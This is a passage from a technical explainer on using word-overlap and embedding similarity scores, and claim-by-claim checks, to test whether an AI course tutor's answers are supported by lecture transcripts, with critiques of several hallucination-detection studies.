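Many papers report word overlap as ROUGE, a family of measures designed for judging summaries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines ROUGE-N as the recall of N-word sequences. ROUGE-L is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the source. For B, the series is "3 percent … that the null is true", so the score is 7/28 = 0.25.

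ROUGE doesn't always refer to the same calculation. *ManuRAG* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for manufacturing, and *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (2026) both use the name for the F1 score. Claim A's ROUGE-1 could therefore be 0.64 or 0.78, depending on which calculation a paper uses.

### Comparing meanings

An answer that explains the lecture in simpler words will share fewer words with it, so counting shared words gives good explanations lower scores. Comparing embeddings is one way to avoid this. The program calculates cosine similarity as the search does, but compares the passages with the tutor's answer instead of the student's question.

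BERTScore compares the texts token by token. A language model gives every token its own embedding, which depends on the words around it, so "mean" in "the sample mean" gets a different embedding from "mean" in "what does this mean". The program then matches each token with its closest counterpart in the other text:

precision = average, over the answer's tokens, of the highest cosine similarity to any source token

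recall = average, over the source's tokens, of the highest cosine similarity to any answer token

F1 combines them as before. (One paper, *Towards an AI-based knowledge assistant for goat farmers based on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), prints this last formula without the factor of 2. Two identical texts would then score 0.5 instead of 1.)

Raw BERTScores tend to fall within a narrow range because almost every token has a fairly close match somewhere. *COMPASS* (2026), a paper on checking AI systems for compliance, explains that developers can spread the scores out by rescaling them against a baseline. The usual formula is (s − b)/(1 − b), where s is the raw score and b is the baseline, the average score for unrelated texts. With a baseline of 0.83, a raw score of 0.86 becomes 0.18.

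A cross-encoder, the type of model search systems use for reranking, can consider how the words in two texts relate to each other, but it has to run once for every pair of texts. Comparing a four-sentence answer with 100 passages takes 400 runs of a cross-encoder but only 104 of an embedding model, which runs once for each sentence and passage. The 100 passage runs can happen before any student asks a question.

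Some of these measures agree with human judgement much better than others. *SEFORA* (2026), a study of feedback on student essays, compared several of them with people's ratings of how similar two comments were. The correlations were below 0.1 for BLEU and chrF, which count shared sequences of words or characters, and below 0.3 for BERTScore and two small embedding models. A large OpenAI embedding model reached 0.67, but only after the researchers put a short description of the material in front of each comment. They considered even 0.67 too low for reliable evaluation. The study matched short comments with each other, so the correlations could be different for answers and lecture passages.

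### Choosing which parts to compare

A program can apply any of these measures to a whole lecture, a passage or a single sentence, and this choice can change the score as much as the choice of measure does.

The crudest method compares the whole answer with the whole lecture. This inflates word precision, because almost any full-length lecture contains the words "a", "in" and "there". Adding those three words to the source raises the word precision of B from 0.73 to 0.91, C from 0.30 to 0.40 and D from 0.13 to 0.25, without adding support for any of them. With embeddings, a single list of numbers represents fifty minutes of speech, so a detail from one minute has little effect on it. Many embedding models also drop any text beyond a fixed length.

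Comparing the answer with its best-matching passage avoids this, but still produces one score for the whole answer. To find out which parts match, a program has to score each sentence separately. If sim is the chosen measure, a sentence aᵢ gets the score

sᵢ = the highest value of sim(aᵢ, p) for any passage p

The program then combines the sentence scores, usually by taking their average or their minimum. Applied to an answer that consists of claims A to D, with the 28-word passage as the source, word precision gives these results:

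| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole answer | 25/47 = 0.53 |
| Highest sentence score | 1.00 |
| Average sentence score | 0.54 |
| Lowest sentence score | 0.13 |

The answer looks perfect if we use its highest score and very poor if we use its lowest. Its average of 0.54 comes from one exact copy, one close match and two sentences with almost nothing in common with the passage, but four mediocre matches could produce the same average. The minimum picks out D, but a sentence such as "Let me know if you'd like an example" can easily produce a low minimum too, because it resembles nothing in the lecture. Long answers also tend to have a lower minimum because they have more sentences that might score badly.

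The score also depends on how many passages a sentence is compared with. A program that searches an entire course will find something similar to almost any sentence on the subject, so unsupported sentences score higher than they would against the cited passage alone. Comparing a sentence only with the passage it cites is stricter and also tests the citation, but it gives a low score to a supported sentence that cites the wrong passage.

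Developers can keep the same arrangement but test for entailment instead of similarity. *EduGuard* (2026) describes a programming tutor that uses this test to score each claim against its best passage. The tutor counts a claim as unsupported if it scores below 0.65, and rewrites the answer if more than 20 percent of its claims are unsupported.

### How one strong match can hide weak coverage

The difference between a highest and an average score shows clearly in the results of Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenT*. They built an assistant for employees of Bloomberg, the financial information company, that answers questions from internal documents. It uses word overlap to check its evidence before it writes the answer:

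1. A language model copies relevant passages from the retrieved documents, word for word.
2. A program calculates what share of each passage's five-word sequences occurs in the document that the model named as its source.
3. If the share is above 0.7, the program keeps the passage. If it is lower but not zero, the program cuts the part that doesn't match.
4. If nothing matches, the program looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents. It corrects the link if it finds the text and drops the passage if it doesn't.
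5. The model writes an answer from the remaining passages.

Word overlap works here because the passages are supposed to be exact copies. In tests with the larger of two models, the filter kept 91 percent of the passages and reduced the share with partly unsupported content from 10.7 to 0.6 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced that share to 0.2 percent, but the filter then kept only 81 percent.

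Kabra and colleagues compared the finished answers with the cited documents and did the same for two simpler methods. One told the model to add citations as it wrote, and the other told it to cite a source after every sentence. The test used about 500 questions from an earlier trial with 55 employees.

They calculated word precision, which they call "answer coverage", and two scores from a cross-encoder. For the latter, they divided each answer and document into windows of 256 tokens, with a new window starting every 50 tokens. If s(aᵢ, dⱼ) is the score for answer window aᵢ and document window dⱼ, then

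SemMax = the highest s(aᵢ, dⱼ) for any pair of windows

SemRecall = the average, over all answer windows aᵢ, of the highest s(aᵢ, dⱼ) for any dⱼ

SemMax depends only on the best match in the answer, while SemRecall depends on the whole answer. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Model | One-word precision | Five-word precision | SemMax | SemRecall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
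| Citations while writing | 8B | 0.733 | 0.331 | 3.280 | −0.390 |
| Citations while writing | 70B | 0.887 | 0.436 | 4.100 | 1.930 |
| Citation after every sentence | 8B | 0.736 | 0.309 | 4.168 | 0.439 |
| Citation after every sentence | 70B | 0.897 | 0.431 | 4.320 | 2.360 |
| EvidenT | 8B | 0.998 | 0.993 | 5.360 | 4.390 |
| EvidenT | 70B | 0.999 | 0.990 | 5.990 | 5.450 |

The cross-encoder scores are raw outputs that have no fixed range and can be negative. A score s is usually converted to a scale from 0 to 1 with 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns 3.28 into 0.96 and −0.39 into 0.40. The answers in the first row therefore typically contained one stretch that matched a document well, but their average match was poor.

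The second and third rows show that SemMax can be misleading by itself. The smaller model with a citation after every sentence had a slightly higher SemMax than the larger model with ordinary citations (4.168 against 4.100), but a much lower SemRecall (0.439 against 1.930). A developer who looked only at the best match would have rated the two setups about equal.

EvidenT's scores are high partly because the researchers scored its copied passages along with the statements in its answers. Copied passages are bound to match their source, and the researchers included them for no other method. EvidenT's answers also stay very close to the original wording. A tutor that explains a lecture in simpler language should score lower on five-word sequences even if every sentence is supported. Kabra and colleagues note that EvidenT isn't intended for answers with much paraphrasing.

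The paper's text reports that the larger model improves SemMax by about 13 percent, but the scores in the table imply an improvement of 39 percent over the better of the simpler methods. The SemMax scale has no natural zero, so neither percentage means much.

Windows of 256 tokens would be too coarse for most tutors. Claims A to D contain 47 words, so all four would fit into one window. SemMax and SemRecall would then be identical, and the invented recommendation in D would not be scored separately.

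### Similarity to a reference answer

Many papers that report "semantic similarity" compare the answer with a reference answer instead of its source. A person or a model writes the reference answer in advance as an example of a good reply. A high score then means that the answer resembles the reference answer, not that the lecture supports it.

*Intra-Video Temporal-Aware RAG* (Shafiq, Ejaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces LectQA-Vid, a test set of 3,000 questions on 100 computer science videos, each two to five minutes long. Half the questions are multiple-choice and half are open-ended. On the open-ended questions, the paper's system had a semantic similarity of 0.71 to 0.77, depending on difficulty, and a word-level F1 of only 0.16 to 0.29. Both figures compare the system's answers with ones that people wrote after watching the videos. The semantic similarity is the cosine similarity of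 the two answers' embeddings, so the calculation doesn't use the lecture itself.

Paraphrasing can explain much of the gap between the two figures. Suppose the reference answer to the p-value question is "Results this unusual would occur 3 in 100 times if nothing were going on." Claim A means roughly the same, but the two share only the words "this", "would", "3", "if" and "were". LectQA-Vid's F1 counts each different word once, so A has 17 words and the reference has 14. Precision is 5/17, recall is 5/14 and F1 is 0.32.

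Extra words in an answer also lower its score. If the reference is five words long and the tutor's answer contains all five among 25 different words, recall is perfect but precision is 0.2, so F1 is 0.33.

The embedding score may also be too generous, since answers on the same subject tend to have similar embeddings whether or not they are right. A similarity of 0.7 therefore shouldn't be read as 70 percent correct. In one of Shafiq and colleagues' examples, the system was asked which algorithms a lecture discussed. It answered Prim's algorithm, but the correct answer was linear and logistic regression, decision trees and convolutional neural networks. The researchers call the system's answer "thematically compatible yet factually incorrect". On the multiple-choice questions, the system chose the correct option 50 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

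The open-ended results come from 500 questions, supposedly all about the ten videos set aside for testing. Those videos have only 150 open-ended questions, so most of the 500 must be about videos the researchers had assigned to training or tuning.

In *AI University*, Shojaei, Gulati and colleagues (2025) also measured similarity to reference answers, for a tutor in a course on the finite element method, a technique for engineering simulations. They trained a Llama model on questions and answers that GPT-4o had generated from the course's textbook, lecture transcripts and assignments, keeping 465 of these pairs for testing. The trained model's answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.879 to GPT-4o's, compared with 0.818 for the original model, and were closer than the original model's on 86 percent of the questions.

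These reference answers come from the course, which makes them a better substitute for the lecture than most. But the model had trained on thousands of other answers by GPT-4o, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4o's style. In a separate test on 80 student questions, reviewers judged 52 percent of the trained model's answers sufficient, compared with 92.5 percent of GPT-5's. Both tests used the models without retrieval, so the similarity scores don't measure how well the finished tutor searches the course or links its answers to moments in the lecture videos.

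Some papers make the two comparisons separately. *Enhancing Scientific Literature Chatbots with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses cosine similarity for resemblance to a reference answer and "faithfulness" for support in the retrieved text. *Acharya 2.0* (2026), about a tutor that teaches in Hindi, also reports them separately. With Mistral as its language model, the tutor had a cosine similarity to the reference answers of 0.545 and a support rate of 0.481. With Gemma, similarity was 0.34 lower, at 0.202, but the support rate was only 0.07 lower, at 0.407.

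Other scores have similar names but compare different things. The *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026), a course tutor, uses a measure called "answer relevancy". A language model reads the tutor's answer and writes questions that the answer would fit, and a program calculates their average cosine similarity to the student's actual question. An invented answer can score well if it addresses the question directly. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026), a study of simulated patients for medical training, "conversational grounding" is the similarity between a doctor's question and the patient's reply.

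### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

To use similarity as an automatic check, a developer has to choose the score below which the tutor withholds or flags an answer. No single threshold suits every system. In *CRISS* (2026), which describes a chatbot for people who maintain cancer records, the same answers, compared with reference answers, scored 0.105 on ROUGE, 0.580 on BERTScore and 0.496 on cosine similarity.

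Cosine similarities also vary widely with the embedding model and the kind of text. *ReGround* (2026) pairs reviewers' comments on research papers with the exact parts they refer to. The average similarity of these correct pairs was 0.377, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject many of them.

| Source | Texts compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Shojaei and colleagues | Trained model's answer and reference answer | 0.88 |
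| Shafiq and colleagues | System's answer and reference answer | 0.71–0.77 |
| *Analyzing Public Discourse on Urbanism* | Chatbot's answer and retrieved text | 0.73 |
| *Acharya 2.0* | Tutor's answer and reference answer | 0.20–0.55 |
| *ReGround* | Reviewer's comment and its evidence | 0.38 |

The third row is closest to what a course tutor would need, because its test compares answers with their source. *Analyzing Public Discourse on Urbanism* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about cities from YouTube comments. For each of 20 test questions, the researchers compared the answer with 12 retrieved passages. They counted an answer as grounded if its ROUGE-1 recall was at least 0.15 for any of the passages. In three runs of the test, 10, 25 and 35 percent of the answers met this threshold.

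The cosine similarities, which ranged from 0.639 to 0.815, suggest that the answers were much better than the ROUGE result indicates. In spot checks, relevant pairs of texts had scored about 0.65 to 0.75, and irrelevant pairs no more than 0.25. The researchers conclude that the chatbot was mostly paraphrasing and that the ROUGE result is a lower limit.

That result depended heavily on the threshold. In the best run, 7 of the 20 answers passed, but most of the others fell just short, and 19 would have passed with a threshold of 0.10. Length may also have kept the scores down. The paper doesn't specify which text was the reference for recall, but if it was the answer, a 30-word comment could cover at most 15 percent of a 200-word answer, however faithful the answer was.

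BERTScore stayed between about 0.83 and 0.86 whether or not a comment was relevant, so it was no help in this case. The researchers attribute this to comparing long answers with short, informal comments. Lecture passages are longer and usually more formal, so BERTScore might work better for a tutor.

### What similarity scores are useful for

A developer can interpret a similarity score more easily by also scoring unrelated texts. *ChatGPT versus UpToDate in Preclinical Medical Education* compares the keywords in ChatGPT's answers with those in a medical reference work, and uses randomised text as a baseline. The study of simulated patients compares its scores with those of human actors who answered the same questions. The urbanism researchers had no such baseline, and they acknowledge that their high cosine similarities may partly reflect the shared subject.

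The developer of a course tutor could score each answer twice, once against the passage it cites and once against a random passage from the same lecture. If the two sets of scores are about the same, the measure is detecting only that both texts are about statistics. If they are clearly different, the developer could reasonably start looking for a threshold in the gap between them.

Similarity is best at catching answers that have nothing to do with the course. If a student asks the statistics tutor about p-values and the reply is about parking permits, the answer will share few terms with any lecture, and its embedding will probably be far from that of every passage. The check is also fast. In EvidenT, the word-overlap step added almost no time, and most of the extra two seconds per question came from running the language model twice.

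Developers can also use similarity to compare versions of a tutor on the same questions. When Shafiq and colleagues removed the descriptions of slides and other images from their system, its overall similarity to the reference answers fell to 0.56. Removing the filter that limits the search to the right part of the video reduced it to 0.37. A drop that large is worth investigating, but developers can't tell the cause from the score. The 0.37 score is puzzling because a simpler system with no time filter scored 0.61 in another of their tests. The filter also seems to rely on the time spans that annotators marked for each question, which a tutor wouldn't have when a real student asks something.

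A developer can also compare scores over time by recording the average each week and reading some of the answers if it suddenly falls, for instance after a change of language model or a new batch of transcripts. The embedding model, passage length and method of combining sentence scores have to stay the same, since changing any of them can shift the average even if the answers haven't changed. A different mix of questions can shift it too, so a fixed set of test questions gives a clearer signal than the questions students ask each week.

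## What similarity scores miss

*Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) averages the best-match scores of an answer's sentences and treats a high average as a sign that the source supports the answer well. The p-value example shows why this is risky. The false claim B ("a 3 percent chance that the null is true") had a word precision of 0.73, well above the 0.30 for claim C, a true claim about Fisher.

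A grounding check should flag C, but a good explanation can score almost as low as C does. The earlier rewording of claim A, "Results this unusual would occur 3 in 100 times if nothing were going on", shares 5 of its 14 words with the transcript, a precision of 0.36. Any threshold low enough to accept this rewording would also accept B.

### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Two rates describe how well a check works at a given threshold:

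detection rate = unsupported answers flagged / all unsupported answers

false alarm rate = supported answers flagged / all supported answers

Suppose claims A to D and the rewording are five separate answers. The lecture supports A and the rewording but not B, C or D. The table shows what happens if a program flags every answer whose word precision is below a threshold.

| Threshold | Flagged answers | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
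|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | C, D | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | C, D, rewording | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.80 | B, C, D, rewording | 1 | 1/2 |

The check catches B only at a threshold that also flags the rewording. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate. A program that flagged 80 percent of answers at random would, on average, have detection and false alarm rates of 80 percent.

Some studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported answer is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

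### Small changes that alter the meaning

Four kinds of change can make a supported statement false or misleading while leaving most of its words in place:

- **Negation:** "This is not the probability that the null is true" loses its "not".
- **A swapped number:** "3 percent of the time" becomes "30 percent of the time".
- **Reversed cause and effect:** "Stress causes poor sleep" becomes "Poor sleep causes stress".
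- **A dropped condition:** "If the null were true, data at least this extreme would turn up 3 percent of the time" loses everything before the comma.

Word precision stays at 1.00 for three of these changes because every remaining word is in the source. Swapping the number lowers claim A's score only from 1.00 to 0.94.

Embeddings represent more than a list of words, but according to Marín (2026) in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, the usual training method gives similar embeddings to texts that share vocabulary, topic and sentence structure, whether or not the texts are true.

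Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested how embedding models handle negation, using sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence in each pair. People had rated one pair, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine models scored the first sentence as more similar to its own negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same score.

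That example is worse than average. Across the sentence pairs that people had rated most alike, eight general-purpose models scored the paraphrase above the negation about 77 percent of the time. The negated sentences still had similarity scores between 0.6 and 1, so a check with a threshold in that range would pass many of them.

Similarity scores can be even worse at detecting negation in long text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that are identical except that one has "may" where the other has "may very well", and reports a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raised the similarity to 0.98. Lecture passages are usually longer still, so a single "not" is an even smaller part of the text.

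Embeddings do contain some information about negation. Cao used only 200 examples to learn which entries helped distinguish paraphrases from negations, and gave those entries more weight. On a harder test, in which models had to choose the right paraphrase from three candidates, this raised the average score of the eight models from 59 to 74 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. A larger model built on Qwen2 scored 82 percent without the adjustment. Developers can therefore reduce this weakness by choosing the embedding model carefully.

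Similarity scores also often miss differences between numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave an investor a 20 percent stake and the other gave the same investor 5 percent. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best result for any model and number format was 74 percent, on numbers such as 0.8. The average for four-digit whole numbers was exactly 50 percent.

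A grounding check has an easier task, because it compares a claim with a passage that contains the original number. An exact copy will score higher than a copy with a changed number, but the gap may depend little on the size of the error. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that in 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers followed their spelling more closely than their value. Such a model may give p = 0.03 and p = 0.93 a high similarity score because they differ by one character. For numeric conditions, *TabEmbed* (2026) found that the similarity between "Revenue greater than 500" and a range of values often bore little relation to whether the values were above 500.

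None of these tests covers reversed causes or dropped conditions. If Marín's explanation is right, embeddings should handle both badly, because neither error changes the vocabulary or topic. Tutors do drop conditions. For example, CourseChat's exact-quotation check passed an answer that presented a conditional benefit of holding cash as guaranteed.

### Good explanations that score badly

A tutor may compare a 3 percent p-value to a fair coin landing heads five times in a row, which happens about 3 percent of the time. The comparison helps a student who didn't follow the lecture, but the transcript never mentions coins. A Spanish translation of claim A would share almost nothing with the English transcript except the number 3. Embedding models trained on several languages can match translations, but a threshold chosen for English answers may not work for translated ones.

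Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, show how much supported answers can vary. They analysed 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about American companies' official filings. A language model had written one faithful and one false answer for each question. The researchers calculated what share of each answer's three-word sequences appeared in the source.

| Answers | A quarter score below | Median | A quarter score above |
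|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.150 | 0.545 | 0.908 |
| False | 0.241 | 0.338 | 0.453 |

Faithful answers had a higher median similarity score than false ones, but their scores also fell at both ends of the scale. Most false answers scored in between because they changed or added details in text that otherwise followed the source. A check that flagged everything below 0.241 would catch only a quarter of the false answers and would also flag more than a quarter of the faithful ones.

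Chen, Zhu and Wang attribute the low scores among faithful answers to loose paraphrasing. Length may also contribute, because at least a quarter of the faithful answers were one or two words long, too short to contain a three-word sequence.

### The Semantic Illusion

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, measured what these weaknesses mean for an automatic check. The study combined three scores, for which a higher value means a more suspicious answer:

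- **Retrieval-attribution divergence** is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the whole answer and any retrieved document.
- **Semantic entailment calibration** uses a small model trained to recognise entailment. The model estimates how likely each document is to entail each sentence of the answer. The program keeps the best estimate for each sentence, takes the lowest of these, and subtracts it from 1.
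- **Token-level factual grounding** is the share of the answer's content tokens whose similarity to every token in the source is below 0.3.

The overall score is the average of the three.

Sinha wanted a threshold that would catch 95 percent of hallucinations, and set it with a method called conformal prediction. A program scores a set of answers known to contain hallucinations and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If there are n of these answers and the check may miss a share α of them, the threshold is the score in position

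k = (n + 1) × α, rounded up

With 595 answers and α = 0.05, (n + 1) × α is 29.8, so the threshold is the 30th lowest score. 566 of the answers (95 percent) score at least that high. The check should catch about the same share of new hallucinations if they resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The method does not guarantee any limit on the false alarm rate.

| Test set | Unsupported answers | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
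|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | False answers written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Errors from six language models, marked by people | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | Errors in GPT-3's short biographies, marked by people | 96.5% | 50% |

Swapped answers were easy to catch because their scores averaged 0.49, compared with 0.11 for supported answers, and the two groups didn't overlap. On HaluEval, false answers averaged 0.33 and supported answers averaged 0.30. Catching 95 percent of the false answers there required lowering the threshold from 0.474 to 0.060, which also flagged every supported answer.

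Each of the three scores also failed on HaluEval when used alone, with false alarm rates of 98 to 100 percent. Sinha then tried other methods on the same benchmark:

| Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A large OpenAI embedding model | 95% | 100% |
| Cross-encoder | 95% | 99% |
| Two entailment models combined | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as a model judge | 67% | 7% |

Sinha used a language model as the judge, asking it whether each answer was faithful to its document. From these results, Sinha concludes that similarity scores cannot detect hallucinations from modern chatbots, because they keep the style and subject of a correct answer, but that a model that reasons about the facts can detect them. In a manual review of 30 HaluEval errors, 87 percent were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences.

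### Why artificial errors make a check look good

The result on Natural Questions was perfect because the false answers were taken from other questions. Sinha chose questions on the same broad topic, but their answers still had little in common with the document. It would be similarly easy to catch a statistics tutor that answered a question about p-values with a fact about sampling. Tutors more often make errors like claim B, which use the right words from the right passage.

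HaluEval's errors are also artificial, although Sinha calls them real. To create them, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) instructed ChatGPT to write two plausible but wrong answers to each question, then to keep the one that seemed more plausible and closer to the right answer. This selection makes the errors harder for a similarity score to detect than swapped answers.

Text written to be false can also have a recognisable style or length, so a detector can do well on a test that uses such text without comparing the answers with their sources. In the company filings, false answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often detected hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods, and that HaluEval's false answers also tended to be longer.

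Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a language model to detect errors and tested it on several benchmarks. On HaluEval it caught 99 percent of the false answers with almost no false alarms. On RAGTruth's questions, where the errors arose naturally, it caught 70 percent, and the published figures imply a false alarm rate of about 9 percent. Ready-made checkers show a similar drop. In *RAGognizer* (2026), the fact-checking model MiniCheck had an AUROC of 0.81 on HaluEval and 0.63 on RAGTruth.

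### How far Sinha's conclusion holds

Sinha worked alone, and some of the samples are small. The 88 percent false alarm rate on RAGTruth comes from 65 supported answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77 to 95 percent. About 92 percent of the WikiBio biographies contained errors, so the 50 percent figure comes from only about 19 error-free ones. The paper also gives the judge's false alarm rate as 11 percent in an appendix but 7 percent everywhere else.

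*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that the people who labeled RAGTruth's answers missed many unsupported statements. Some of the flags counted as Sinha's false alarms may therefore be correct.

The comparison with the judge is uneven because the judge caught only 67 percent of the false answers. Sinha estimates that the similarity check would still have a false alarm rate of about 78 percent at that detection rate, so the judge remains far ahead. But Sinha reports the entailment models' false alarms only at a detection rate of 93 percent, and they might raise far fewer at 67 percent. The results therefore don't show that the task requires a reasoning model.

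The demand for a high detection rate explains part of the failure, because a few false answers that closely match their source are enough to lower the threshold for every answer. But relaxing the target to 80 percent reduced the false alarm rate on HaluEval only to 90 percent, which is still worse than flagging answers at random.

A worse-than-random result suggests that something about HaluEval made supported answers look unsupported. The cause may be their length, since a correct answer there can be a single word, such as "Conservative", whose embedding will not closely resemble a whole paragraph's. Most tutors write longer answers, so a similarity check might do less badly on them than on HaluEval.

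Marín's results on the same benchmark contradict the claim that embeddings cannot separate its correct answers from its false ones. Marín divided the angle between the embeddings of the answer and the question by the angle between those of the answer and the source. This ratio is above 1 when the answer is closer to the source than to the question, and it had an average AUROC of 0.81. Plain cosine similarity between the answer and the question reached 0.94, although it doesn't use the source. Marín also found that HaluEval's false answers were often far from the correct ones, which is puzzling because the benchmark's creators had tried to keep the false answers that were closest to the correct ones.

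However, Marín largely agrees with Sinha on more natural errors. A person without expert knowledge answered 212 questions from memory, and Marín matched the lengths of these false answers to those of correct ones. Four embedding models placed the correct answer closer to the question than the false one in 69 to 78 percent of pairs, where guessing would score 50 percent. On HaluEval, they did so in 88 to 97 percent of pairs.

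Cosine similarity did even worse on common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong, its AUROC was 0.37, which means that the false answer was usually closer to the question than the true one. Claim B is a misconception of this kind. These tests show that a popular error can have a high similarity score, but they compared answers with questions, so they don't show how closely B would match the lecture.

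Sinha also predicts that similarity checks will get worse as models improve, because better models' mistakes are more plausible. The study doesn't test this properly, because its answers come from models released in 2023 or earlier and its benchmarks differ in much more than the model. Within RAGTruth, the false alarm rate was about the same for answers from OpenAI's models (89 percent), Llama 2 (86 percent) and Mistral (88 percent).

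Later work also found that language models can detect many of these errors. In tests by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge caught 87 percent of HaluEval's false answers and 86 percent of the unsupported answers to RAGTruth's questions. Their figures imply false alarm rates of about 24 percent on HaluEval and 20 percent on RAGTruth, so this judge caught more errors than Sinha's but also raised more false alarms. *SIRIN* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.89 for GPT-5.4-mini on RAGTruth's three kinds of task, and 0.92 to 0.94 for a much smaller model trained on the benchmark.

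### Combining similarity with other checks

Sinha's entailment test imitated the system in *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025), which did much better. The original system caught 97 percent of HaluEval's false answers to questions, and its precision and accuracy imply a false alarm rate of about 1.6 percent. It combines the scores of two entailment models with word overlap and text length, using a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each.

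The classifier learned from HaluEval's own examples, in which length can indicate which answers are false, so this result doesn't show that word overlap made the difference. On summaries, removing overlap and length together lowered the F1 score by 1.3 points, from 76.8 to 75.5, while removing the entailment signal lowered it by 4.5 points. Similarity may have helped a little, but the test doesn't separate its effect from that of length.

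A signal that needs little computing can also fail to improve a strong check. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, measured how much each sentence's probability under a language model fell when the source was removed. The probability should fall for a supported sentence but change little for one that the model could have written from memory. On RAGTruth, the signal had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75 and, with a small model, needed about a forty-seventh of a judge's computing. The judge and a fact-checker that received the whole source were more accurate, and adding the signal improved neither. Although the signal isn't a similarity score, the result suggests that developers should measure whether a combination helps before they build one.

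Sinha suggests another arrangement, in which similarity scores screen the answers and a judge examines only those flagged. With Sinha's scores, this would save the judge little work, because a screen set to catch 80 percent of HaluEval's false answers would also flag 90 percent of the supported ones. The other 20 percent of the false answers would never reach the judge.

### Reading a high, a middling or a low score

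What counts as a high similarity score depends on the embedding model. Cao found that sentence pairs that people considered very different scored between 0.2 and 0.8 with most models, and between 0.6 and 1 with one family of models. So a score of 0.7 could mean a close match with one model and an unrelated passage with another.

A high cosine similarity shows that an answer and a lecture share a subject, but it is only weak evidence that the lecture supports the answer, because a negated sentence or one with a changed number can score just as high. Long runs of matching words are stronger evidence that the wording came from the lecture. In the company filings, false answers rarely came close to a verbatim match. An answer that closely matches the lecture may still have dropped a "not" or a condition, so a program or a person should compare negations, conditions and numbers directly.

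A middling similarity score doesn't show whether the evidence supports an answer. Most of the false answers about company filings scored in the middle of the range, but so did many faithful ones. Answers in that range need a check that compares each claim with the evidence.

An answer may score low against the passage it cites because the tutor invented something or cited the wrong passage. The tutor may also have paraphrased, used an analogy or answered in another language, or the transcript may be garbled. If the answer scores low against every passage in the course, on a measure that handles paraphrases and the student's language, it probably came from somewhere else. That is a good reason to look for missing support, but not to call the answer false, since claim C would also score low.

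## Checking an answer claim by claim

Similarity scores can't reliably distinguish the lecturer's definition of a p-value from a sentence that contradicts it. A claim-by-claim check tests for support directly, in four steps:

1. A program splits the answer into separate claims.
2. It fetches evidence for each claim, which may be the cited passage, everything the tutor retrieved, or the best matches from the whole course.
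3. A model or a person decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
4. The program calculates the share of claims that have support:

support rate = supported claims / all claims

In the p-value example, the lecture supports claim A (the definition), contradicts B (a 3 percent chance that the null is true), and contains nothing about C (Fisher) or D (the invented recommendation). The support rate is 1/4 = 0.25. This rate counts B and C equally as unsupported, although C is true and B would mislead a student. A developer therefore learns more by also recording which claims the lecture contradicts.

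The result depends on which evidence the program fetches. Citation recall checks each sentence against only the passages it cites, whereas a support rate usually checks claims against everything the tutor retrieved. If the lecturer had mentioned Fisher in week two and the search had missed that passage, claim C would count as absent even though the course supports it. Before concluding that a claim is missing from the course, the program should search all the lectures again, using the claim as the query.

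The share of supported claims can also be averaged over answers or over claims. Suppose one answer makes a single claim, which is supported, and another makes four claims, none of them supported. Averaging the two answers' rates gives 0.5, but pooling the claims gives 0.2, because only one of the five is supported.

### Splitting the answer

*CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence reporting that a prime minister announced a $50 billion stimulus and that unemployment fell to 3.8 percent. These are two claims, and each needs its own evidence. According to *DecMetrics* (2025), a good split into claims covers everything in the original text, adds nothing and repeats nothing. If the program overlooked B, the p-value answer would score 1/3 and its worst error would go unchecked.

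Even reasonable splits can give different scores:

| How the program splits the p-value answer | Supported claims | Support rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| A and B together as one claim | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| D as two claims: the recommendation, and what a confidence interval is | 1 of 5 | 0.20 |
| A as two claims: the calculation assumes the null, and under that assumption such data turn up 3 percent of the time | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |

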